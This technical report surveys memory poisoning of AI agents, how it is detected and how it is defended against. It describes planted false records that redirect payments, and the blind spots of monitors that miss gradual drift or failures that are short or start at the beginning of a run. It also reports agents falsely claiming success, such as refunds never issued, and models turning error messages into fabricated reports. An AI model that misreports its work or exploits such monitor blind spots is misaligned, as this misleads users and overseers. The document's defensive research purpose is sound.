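| Memory system | Task-level reach | Tasks completed |
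|---|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 21.0 → 44.0 | 72.3 → 60.7 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 → 9.3 | 80.5 → 81.4 |
| Letta | 15.3 → 46.3 | 69.5 → 53.7 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 76.7 → 71.8 |
| Memora | 20.4 → 29.8 | 65.7 → 74.2 |

With A-MEM and Letta, the attack became much more effective and the agent completed far fewer of the user's tasks. When the refined poison arrived halfway through Letta's trajectories, it seldom worked, and the agent completed 77% of all tasks. Part of that recovery occurred because half of the tasks now came before the poison. Still, the pattern suggests that an attack that acts often enough can displace the user's work and become easier to notice. Memora's agent, however, completed more tasks with the stronger poison. These runs have no clean baseline, so they can't show how much damage the ordinary poisons had already done.

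Karunanidhi measured a much larger loss using LongMemEval, a test of recall from long chat histories that also supplied MemoryDojo's questions. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three fabricated conversations that repeated a wrong answer. These accounted for only 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. On some of the questions it now missed, the agent repeated the falsehood. On others, the false records displaced the true ones from the search results, leaving the agent with nothing useful to answer from.

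This attack targeted the exact test questions, whereas MemoryDojo's poisons were unrelated to its recall questions. Karunanidhi also tested only one memory system, Karunanidhi's own. Even so, the result shows that a memory can lose most of its value without any visible fault. Someone who doesn't know the right number of playlists would find an answer of 15 as believable as an answer of 20.

*AgentCanary* (2026) also found that contaminated memory can interfere with ordinary tasks as well as safety, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it much better than most models. Performance is therefore least likely to drop when the false record is mostly unrelated to the work being measured and the agent seldom acts on it.

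### Twenty-two silent incidents in one system

Benchmarks can't show how long a fault would last in daily use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied this in a working personal assistant. (This is separate from Wu and colleagues' experiment on unfinished jobs.) The assistant uses OpenClaw to connect language models to WhatsApp and Discord. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, keeps more than 1,100 notes and sends its owner regular summaries and analyses.

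Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automated indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, which kept passing through most of the incidents. People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent and noticing something odd, such as a shallow summary or a missing analysis.

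The 13-hour incident began when the agent finished a job and saved a note to itself, "task complete", in a file whose name seemed ordinary. The surrounding software reserved that file, and if it contained any text, the model had to reply with a short status code whenever nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code before delivering the message, so the user got no answer to anything during that time, although every component worked as designed.

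In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive kept failing because the operating system was denying access. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as a normal result. Similarly, 67 monitoring checks passed for months without running any code because of a mix-up over where their code was stored.

Wu later reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the automated audit could have caught them beforehand. The audit could not have fully caught any, and would have given a partial warning in two. Checks added after the incidents would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

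### Errors turned into believable reports

Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for failures in which a system turns an internal error into a coherent but false report. When ordinary software breaks, it usually shows an error message or nothing. A language model that receives an error message as input may instead write a convincing but false account of what happened.

Four of the 22 incidents were of this kind. In one, a nightly job used a language model to look for themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character broke some of the requests, and the job saved the resulting error messages where the next step expected summaries. The model that received them wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as part of its routine output.

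In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were a normal message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it was following up on the alert and told the user to give a system program full disk access.

True information can have the same effect if it has no label. One evening summary was given a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and falsely stated that the project had released a new version.

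Agents in other settings also report success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. In telephone support, the figure was only 3%. The simulated customers in those tasks could check whether the problem was fixed, which may have discouraged false claims, but the three types of work also differ in other ways.

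Checking the company's database would expose these false claims. A payment based on a false bank account is harder to catch because the agent's report matches both what it did and the company's records.

Wu's figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so people might notice a smaller share of failures elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which also helped build the system and write the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The study includes only incidents that were silent for a time, so it leaves out any fault that a test caught immediately. This partly explains why the tests look so ineffective. The study also leaves out faults that were still unnoticed when it ended, so the longest may have lasted more than 60 days.

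The incidents Wu describes came from bugs, oversights and operating system quirks, with no sign of an attacker, and many had nothing to do with stored memory. They are good evidence that accidental faults can stay hidden for weeks in a heavily tested system, but they don't show how long a planted record would last.

### Unreliable agents and manipulated agents

From outside, a manipulated agent can look the same as an unreliable one. But unlike an unreliable agent's mistakes, its mistakes consistently benefit the person who planted the record, for instance by sending money to one account or recommending one hotel.

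Suppose the invoice agent pays £8,000 into the wrong account. It may have miscopied a digit and ended up with someone else's account number, or an attacker may have planted the number. In both cases the bank confirms the payment, the agent reports success and the supplier complains weeks later.

The content of a mistake can also be misleading about its cause. Wu's assistant told its user to loosen a security setting, which an attacker might have wanted, but the cause was a misplaced alert. One of MemoryDojo's attacks makes the agent recommend a particular hotel, which an agent with a clean memory might also recommend on its merits. A deliberate attack can also look like unreliability, as when Karunanidhi's false records pushed out the true ones and the agent gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's.

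Running the task again can help distinguish a passing mistake from a stored one. An agent that miscopied a digit will probably get it right the second time, while an agent that retrieved the wrong number from memory will probably repeat the error. But a repeated error doesn't show whether an attacker planted the number or the agent saved its own mistake, so investigators would still need to find out who owns the account and how the number got into memory.

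Common performance measures also blur the distinction. An accuracy score counts a misdirected payment as one error, no matter who receives the money. An attack's success rate counts only the outcomes the attacker wanted. Karunanidhi points out that this rate can be low even when an attack has made a memory useless, because an agent that has lost its true records may fail without giving the attacker's answer.

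## Detecting the change in behaviour

People who read an agent's output sometimes notice that something is odd, but a payment to a false account looks normal to them. To catch such errors, a company has to compare the agent's behaviour with something else, such as a rule, the agent's past runs, the known answer to a task, or a source outside the system.

### Tool choice and order

The log of tool calls is usually the easiest thing to check. Xu and colleagues judged their attacks on tool choice and order using only such a log, which listed every tool the agent called, in order, with its inputs.

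Checking the order of an agent's tool calls requires a complete log and a written rule. For an agent that pays invoices, the rule might be that approval comes before any payment above £5,000. A program can check this on every run with very little computation, and it would catch an agent that pays first and asks afterwards. It would miss a false bank account, which changes an input but not the order of the calls.

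Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether tool logs can reveal poisoned memory. In the attacks, an agent took a planted address from memory and sent data to it. When the agent had to search memory with a tool, a search preceded the sending step in all 289 successful attacks that Leong counted. When the surrounding software put the stored text into the context automatically, the log showed no search. A tool log should therefore show when OpenClaw consults its memory but not when Hermes does, since Hermes loads its memory into every session. A company can record these automatic retrievals by also logging the system's own retrievals, which common monitoring standards already support.

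The pattern didn't work as an alarm on its own, because agents also look things up before sending ordinary messages. Across 13 models, it produced false alarms in 25% to 58% of harmless cases. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. Checking the recipient as well didn't solve this, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that advice.

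### Departure from the usual pattern

Because a company can't write a rule for everything, it can use an anomaly detector, which learns what normal runs look like and raises an alarm when a run differs too much from them. The detector needs examples of normal runs and a threshold for how much difference to allow.

Four recent studies tested detectors of unusual behaviour. Three dealt with general failures and one with attacks on teams of agents. None tested the detectors on false records left by an earlier session, so their detection rates may not apply to poisoned memory.

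*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for detecting abnormal behaviour in recorded runs of a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. The methods used 16 measurements of each run, such as the number of steps, the tools called and the time taken. A run counted as abnormal if it left the path an expert had set for that request, called the same agent or tool twice, or produced an error. XGBoost, which learns from labelled examples of normal and abnormal runs, classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 94% of the writing runs correctly. SVDD, which learns from normal runs alone, classified 96% and 89% correctly.

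These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do in ordinary use. Repeated calls were part of the definition of an abnormal run, and the number of tool calls was among the most useful measurements, so the detectors partly learned the rule used to label the runs. More than 60% of the runs were abnormal, and the researchers didn't test whether a detector trained on one assistant worked on the other. The paper also reports 4,275 stock-market runs, but its counts of normal and abnormal runs add up to 4,725.

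The missed cases are more relevant to poisoned memory. XGBoost missed 13 of 438 abnormal stock-market runs, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Some of the missed runs were short and took a wrong path without looping or causing an error. An invoice agent that skips the order check because of a false rule would produce a similar run.

### What simple measurements already reveal

A detector may be measuring little more than the length of a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared detectors with simple measurements that ignore a run's content. Their agent, a small Llama model, did customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. They evaluated each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful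 one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, while transcript length alone reached 0.640 and the number of steps reached 0.716.

Their best single detector used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before each action:

$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t-\mu)/\sigma \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of $d$ activations at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations over successful runs. The result is roughly how many standard deviations the step is from a normal one. Each run gets the score of its most unusual step.

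The activation detector scored 0.787. A language model that read each transcript and judged whether the run had failed scored 0.433, partly because a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. The activation detector's score fell to 0.624 on failures in which no tool had returned an error. Companies that use a model through a provider's service usually can't read its activations.

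### Monitoring each step as it happens

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests monitors that use only what an outside observer can record, such as the text of each step, the tool called and whether the call failed. The study covers 2,823 runs with three frameworks and four models. Dubey trained the monitors on healthy runs and tested them mostly on deliberately introduced failures.

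The main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Of these failures, receiving the wrong document is probably the closest to retrieving a false record.

The monitor adds up small signs of trouble over successive steps:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

In this formula, $z_t$ measures how surprising step $t$ is compared with healthy runs, and $\kappa$ allows for ordinary variation. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and every step scores 0.7, the total rises by 0.2 per step and reaches an alarm level of 5 after 25 steps. Many runs end sooner. Of 771 failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the failure. The monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

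The main monitor caught 66% to 86% of sudden goal changes in four of five datasets, but every monitor of this type missed gradual ones, because each step differs too little from the one before to be surprising. A separate measure of consistency across the whole run detected gradual changes only weakly.

False records may be even harder to detect this way. If the agent reads the record at the start of a task, its behaviour may never change during the run. If a habit based on false records spreads slowly over months while the company keeps updating its sample of normal runs, the monitor may come to classify the habit as normal.

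### Poor transfer between deployments

Dubey also trained a monitor on one Qwen model and used it on a Llama model with matching tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Retraining it on the Llama model's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

A smaller change, making the same model choose its words more randomly, lowered the score of Naagarajan and Streif's detector only from 0.818 to 0.793, and recalibration brought it back to 0.814. A company that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore expect to collect a new sample of normal runs, and it needs some assurance that the agent's memory is clean when it does so.

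### Influence between agents

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) looked for cascades in how agents influence one another. At each turn, their system estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tool results and signs such as errors and delays, then combines them in a table.

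Two numbers summarise the table. $\lambda_1$ is the strength of the main pattern of influence and $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the next one. The gap between them is

$$g = 1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

If the strengths are 4 and 1, the gap is 0.75. If they grow to 5 and 4, the gap shrinks to 0.2. The system enters a watch state when influence is growing and the gap is shrinking, and it raises an alarm if further signs, such as influence spreading across several channels, confirm a cascade.

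The researchers ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks. In AutoGen, the system caught 87% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and it caught 79% within five turns. A language model that read the whole record caught 71%. Averaged over the frameworks, monitoring messages alone lowered detection from 79% to 61%. Much of the evidence was therefore in the other channels. The results for another framework, LLM Debate, are less certain, because its overall AUROC of 0.915 is higher than the score for any attack category.

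Some of these attacks spread through shared memory, but they were injections and collusion within a single run. The method also needs several agents that influence each other. It could flag a false account number spreading through the invoice firm, but it has nothing to measure if a single agent retrieves the number and pays.

### Checks of intermediate results

A program can also check particular results instead of testing whether the run is unusual. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another that confirms the agent made every required call. A further check tests whether each tool's output has a form that the tool can produce. These checks need no training data, but someone has to know what the task requires.

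The recalculation caught 60% of failures, and adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%. Neither flagged any of 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the anomaly monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. The unchanged checks caught 93% of failures on 120 later runs, again with no false alarms.

At the invoice firm, the check on required calls would expose a skipped approval. Recalculating the total would expose the false 10% discount only if the recalculation ignored figures retrieved from memory.

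A failed check can help the agent correct the run. When Dubey returned agents to their last fact-gathering step and told them which check had failed, they fixed 45% of failures, compared with 16% when they just tried again. But fixing a run doesn't remove any false record from memory, where it can mislead the next run.

### Fixed test tasks at intervals

A company can give the agent the same test tasks every week and compare its answers with known correct answers. The tests should use a copy of the agent's current memory, so that they can expose false records without adding new ones to the original.

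*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes seven memory systems that were asked at session 50 which bank a user's budgeting app worked with. Six named the bank linked to another person's app. Further tests traced the error to the write step in Mem0 and to retrieval in several others, so the same wrong answer can have different causes.

Test tasks can reveal problems only in the situations they cover, so a false record about the paper supplier will go unnoticed if every test invoice is from someone else. *ConMem* (2026), a system for deciding which memories to keep, suggests a way to choose tasks. For each memory, it creates one task where the memory should help, one where it is irrelevant, and one where circumstances have changed so that using it would be risky. It then compares the agent's responses with and without the memory.

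Small changes to a familiar task can also expose a false memory. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. The altered task kept the word but asked for the plain total, which was 61. The agent recognised that 61 was correct and still answered 122.

In another case from the same work, the agent was more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, so confidence is a poor warning sign. Dubey's results support this, since leaving out the model's word-by-word uncertainty did not change the monitor's AUROC.

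### Comparison with an outside source of truth

Dubey concludes that telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, can't show that a well-formed number is wrong. A stranger's account number is well-formed, so the firm has to check it against a source outside the agent, such as the supplier's contract or the bank's record of the account holder's name.

The source used to check the agent's memory has to be independent of that memory. If the agent copied a false account number into the supplier database, the database will match the memory. The source also has to be up to date, since an old contract would make a genuine change of account look like fraud. This kind of check also misses false preferences that have no written source to compare them with.

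A second language model counts as an outside source only if it can look up evidence. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 examples. The model detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It detected every case of goal drift but only 18% of cases where the agent's information had been corrupted.

### Counterfactual replay

An alarm can show that a run went wrong without showing that memory caused it. Counterfactual replay tests the cause by running the same task again with one thing changed. Suppose the invoice agent paid a supplier before getting approval, and an investigator suspects a stored rule about instant transfers. The test would go as follows:

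1. Make a copy of the memory, accounts and mailbox as they stood before the task, and block real payments and emails.
2. Open a fresh session with no earlier conversation, make the original request, and let the agent use its full memory.
3. Restore the copy, open another fresh session, and make the same request with memory empty.
4. Restore the copy again and make the request in a fresh session with only the suspected record removed.
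5. Repeat each version many times, discarding whatever the agent writes to memory, and compare how often it pays before approval.

The table shows how an investigator might read the results. The percentages are invented.

| Full memory | No memory | Suspected record removed | Likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 22% | 2% | 2% | The record caused most of the early payments. |
| 22% | 2% | 22% | Something in memory caused them, but removing this record isn't enough. |
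| 22% | 22% | 22% | The cause is elsewhere, such as the model or its instructions. |

If emptying the memory helps but removing the suspect record doesn't, another record may repeat the same rule, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. *ReplayLens* (2026) mentions a method that addresses this by testing a record alone and with the rest of memory.

The fresh session matters because an old conversation can preserve a record's influence after the record is deleted. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one search result partway through a search task and replays the task from there, keeping the earlier steps. That works for a document that first appears at that point, but a memory record may already have shaped the earlier steps.

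Misbehaviour in a fresh session doesn't by itself show that memory is responsible, since a model might misbehave anyway. The comparison also needs runs without the record, like the clean-memory controls that Xu and colleagues used.

### Making the comparison fair

Emptying memory also removes true records, so the agent may behave differently only because it lacks information. Removing even one record or step can put an agent in an unusual situation. For this reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) has the agent make the decision again instead of removing steps. An investigator can also test the agent with the suspected record replaced by a harmless one of the same length.

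Restoring a removed record is a further test. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots, a robot with a damaged memory succeeded in 6 of 36 trials. Restoring the memory raised this to 20, compared with 26 when the memory was undisturbed. If an agent's early payments stop when the suspected record is removed and resume when it is restored, there is stronger evidence that the record caused them.

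The replay must also reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state at 24 points in runs where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with a 5% failure rate and at 20 of 24 with a 20% rate, because the saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all the copies matched the original.

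The test used no language model, and the mismatches never changed the final result, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. An investigator should still compare an unedited replay with the original run, because agreement among the copies can be misleading. If the model runs on a provider's servers, exact replay may be impossible, and the investigator can then only compare how often the behaviour occurs over repeated runs.

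*ReplayRCA* (2026) includes an unedited replay in its score. It changes one action and lets the agent continue five times, then does the same with the original action:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes after the change}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

If four of five changed runs and one of five unchanged runs succeed, the score is 60 percentage points. The runs are repeated because a single better result may be luck, since redoing one step also redoes every random step after it, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains.

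Replay doesn't always identify a decisive mistake. Naagarajan and Streif looked for one in 596 failed runs and found an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66. In the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. They had labelled the point where it stopped as decisive, so always choosing the last step matched their labels 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs.

A system can also run such comparisons before the agent acts. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, reruns a decision without side effects, varying whether the user's request is masked and whether the outside content is cleaned. If the agent still proposes a payment when the request is masked, but not when the content is cleaned, the content is probably the cause.

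### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the agent pays before approval in 2% of runs without the suspected record and 22% with it. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm, meaning each version of the test, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives

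$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196+0.1716)}{0.04} \approx 38$$

A common refinement gives 41, so the investigator needs about 40 runs in each arm. The arm without the record would produce about one early payment and the other about nine. Smaller effects need far more runs:

| Rate without the record | Rate with it | Runs in each arm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 22% | About 40 |
| 2% | 7% | About 270 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |

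MemoryDojo's ordinary poisons took effect in about 20% of later single-domain tasks with A-MEM and Memora, an effect that 40 runs in each arm can detect. In mixed trajectories that began with a long harmless history, they took effect in about 5%, so an investigator would need hundreds of runs. Five runs are enough to detect only large effects. If the agent paid early in 22% of runs, a set of five would contain no early payments 29% of the time.

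The formula assumes that runs are independent. If the model's settings allow little randomness, 40 runs on the same invoice may give nearly identical results, and testing 40 different invoices would reveal more.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks, and a false record affects 10 of them. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the affected tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real.

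Naagarajan and Streif give the general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A detector that combined several signals caught 63% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that had actually failed, was 98% on test data in which 87% of runs had failed. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. The recommended use of such a detector is to decide which runs people should review first.

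The same arithmetic applies to the other detectors. At the 5% false-alarm rate in the *CASPIAN* tests, 10,000 healthy tasks would set off 500 alarms. Dubey's tests produced no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The evidence is stronger for the check on the form of tool outputs, which raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, making a rate above about 0.2% unlikely.

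### Adding a second, costlier check

The company can run a cheap check on every task and a more expensive one only on the tasks that raise an alarm. The table continues the example with the rates Dubey measured for the Gemini judge. The outside look-up is hypothetical, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheap detector on all 10,000 tasks | 9 | 100 |
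| Gemini judge on all 10,000 tasks | 5 | 520 |
| Cheap detector, then Gemini judge on its alarms | 5 | 5 |
| Cheap detector, then outside look-up on its alarms | 9 | 1 |

Adding the judge raises precision from 8% to about half but loses four of the nine true alarms. The judge might lose more if the record is false, because at the 18% detection rate for corrupted information it would confirm only about two of the nine. The outside look-up does better because it adds evidence that the agent didn't have.

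These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate invoices, more false alarms will remain. The second check also can't catch the affected task that the first check missed.

Reviewing alarms is still much less work than reviewing everything. At ten minutes each, 109 alarms would take a person about 18 hours, while 10,000 tasks would take nearly 1,700. Counterfactual replay would take too many runs at this stage, since 40 runs in each of three arms for every alarm is 13,080 runs, more than the 10,000 original tasks. The firm could look up the account numbers first and replay only the cases that remain unexplained. If one record affected all ten tasks, a single confirmed case may lead investigators to that record.

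## Checking, tracing and repairing what is stored

Detection often begins after a false record has done damage. A company can also check records before an agent uses them, but it needs a way to repair the memory when those checks miss a false record. Suppose the invoice agent receives an email in the paper supplier's name that gives a stranger's bank account as the supplier's new one. The company has several chances to catch the false claim before it sends a payment.

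### Screening at the write

The first chance to catch a poisoned claim comes before the system stores it. Many companies already filter incoming text for prompt injections, and they might expect those filters to catch poisoned records too. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on MPBench's attacks and on ordinary material. They also retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning. The table shows the results as percentages. "Obvious" attacks contain commands or heavy repetition, and "plausible" attacks look like normal facts, past jobs or procedures.

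| Filter | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught | Ordinary material flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its filter, did best without changes, and adapting it didn't help. The paper concludes that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, but this seems to understate how much the other two improved. After retraining, PIGuard caught far more of the plausible attacks, and CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms. Still, no version caught half of the plausible attacks.

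Torres and colleagues found the same weakness using their own attack, GhostWriter. DataFilter caught none of it. A GPT model prompted to look for injections caught 85% of the versions worded as commands, but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

### Why a harmless record can pass

Like the monitors that track an agent's behaviour, a content check can't tell a supplier's real account number from a stranger's.

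Other records do harm only in combination with a particular task. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of advice to deal with urgent-looking emails first. This is reasonable for ordinary office work, but it can lead an agent to prioritise a phishing email that looks urgent. The paper cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned records.

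A record can also become harmful because the write step left something out. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier document with a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. A reviewer who read only the record wouldn't notice that the date was missing.

For these reasons, Dash and colleagues recommend checking what the agent is authorised to store instead of looking only for malicious text.

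### Provenance labels and limits on trust

To apply such a rule, the system needs information about where each record came from. Margalit and colleagues propose storing each record's writer, its source system, the records it was derived from and any later changes. For the claim in the supplier's email, this information could show that it came from outside the company, that the mail agent stored it on 3 March, and that nobody has confirmed it.

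The software around the model should label each stored record with its source, since models are unreliable at tracking sources. Summaries and merged records need to keep the labels of the material they came from.

A label protects the company only if the software acts on it. The table shows limits that the invoice firm might set.

| Source | What it may add | What it may not change by itself |
|---|---|---|
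| The employee giving the task | Preferences for that employee's work | Approval rules |
| The supplier database | Account details | The order of payment steps |
| An email from a supplier | A claim, stored with its source | Account details or recipients |
| A web page | A claim, stored with its source | Anything that affects a payment |

The payment tool could then refuse any account that the database doesn't confirm, even if the agent's model treats the email as genuine. This is more reliable than a prompt instruction to put company rules above stored preferences, because models often fail to follow such instructions.

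Provenance doesn't show that a claim is true. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send a false email whose source is labelled accurately. Strict limits also cause delays, because a genuine change of account has to wait until someone confirms it.

### A write policy that scores the source

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that uses this kind of information. It has three alternative write policies and an optional second check at retrieval. The loosest policy asks a language model only whether a record would be useful. The middle policy has the model score each record for its type ($t$) and origin ($o$), and then calculates a risk:

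$$V = t\,(1-o)$$

A higher $t$ means the record has more power over the agent, and a higher $o$ means a better-known source. The policy rejects a record if $V$ is 0.6 or more, or if its usefulness score is below a set minimum. These examples use the paper's scoring guide.

| Record | Type | Origin | Risk | Passes the risk test? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| An instruction from the user | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | Yes |
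| An instruction in a client's email | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| An instruction in an untrusted email | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| A workflow in an untrusted email | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Contact details in an untrusted email | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Yes |

The formula rates facts and contact details as almost harmless whatever their source, so it would let the false bank account through. This may help explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

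Under the strictest policy, one model applies a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the record could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other records and whether anyone could verify it. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. This policy admitted about 15% of the attacks with three models, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which had difficulty following the format.

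The check at retrieval drops records that are irrelevant to the request or contradict trusted information. It also drops instructions and unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Without a defence, the attack took effect about 60% of the time. The check and the strictest policy together reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12% with three models and to about 20% with Llama.

Torres and colleagues used a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changed deadlines to test how much the defence reduced an agent's usefulness. In an agent using A-MEM, the strictest policy and the retrieval check generally lowered the accuracy score for its answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent called the right tools about as often as before. The researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and they tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

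### Comparing records at retrieval

A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues built, compares the records retrieved for a task with one another. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves several records, four by default.
2. For each record, a model writes out how that record would lead it to handle the request.
3. The system reduces each explanation to a short chain of linked ideas and measures how far each chain departs from the others.
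4. It drops any record whose chain departs too far, and saves that chain as a "lesson" in a separate store.
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the stored lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against direct poisoning of two agents, one for medical records and one for general questions. They used two models and two ways of searching memory, DPR and REALM. Each cell shows the percentage without the defence, then with it.

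| Model and search | Medical: attack succeeds | Medical: ordinary accuracy | General: attack succeeds | General: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 36 | 83 → 71 | 36 → 23 | 63 → 77 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPR | 100 → 36 | 63 → 64 | 48 → 43 | 52 → 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 13 | 77 → 75 | 28 → 18 | 71 → 77 |
| Llama 3 8B, REALM | 100 → 6 | 49 → 39 | 54 → 34 | 60 → 54 |

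The paper's headline figure, a cut of more than 95% in attack success, is consistent with the drop in how often poisoned records got through retrieval in the medical test. The success rate of the whole attack fell by less, and on general questions it fell by only about a tenth to a third. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as minimal, but changes in accuracy on ordinary tasks ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 14.

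In a further medical test, retrieving more records made the defence stronger. The attack succeeded 42% of the time with two records and 4% of the time with eight. Using more records requires more computation, because the model has to reason from each one separately.

A-MemGuard relies on most of the retrieved records being sound. If three of four records are false and agree with each other, the system may drop the true one as the outlier. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence based partly on provenance labels, describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by flooding memory with consistent forgeries. The repair method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) also assumes that only a small share of records is malicious.

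The method also needs something to compare. Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their own benchmark and had to skip the check whenever there was only one record, since a single record can't disagree with a majority. Torres and colleagues argue that the approach doesn't suit memories of facts, because facts don't provide comparable lines of reasoning. For example, the invoice agent's memory may contain ten payments to the supplier's old account and one note about a new one, which could result from either a false claim or a genuine change of bank.

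Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave traces in the records' metadata that a check of the content misses, so they look at the metadata instead. For example, a company could look for a burst of similar records from a few accounts. This wouldn't help with the single email about the supplier's account.

### A separate memory for safety

An agent's software can also check each action just before it happens. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built a second memory for this purpose, which the agent can't read. At every step, a small model updates this shadow memory with the user's aim, signs of danger and any match with known attacks, then uses it to approve or reject the agent's next action.

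One test used attacks that split a harmful job into tool calls that each look innocent. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 8.3%. The agent still completed 17 of the 18 ordinary tasks (94%), though this is a small sample. An untrained version of the defence blocked every attack, but only because it blocked everything, including all ordinary tasks.

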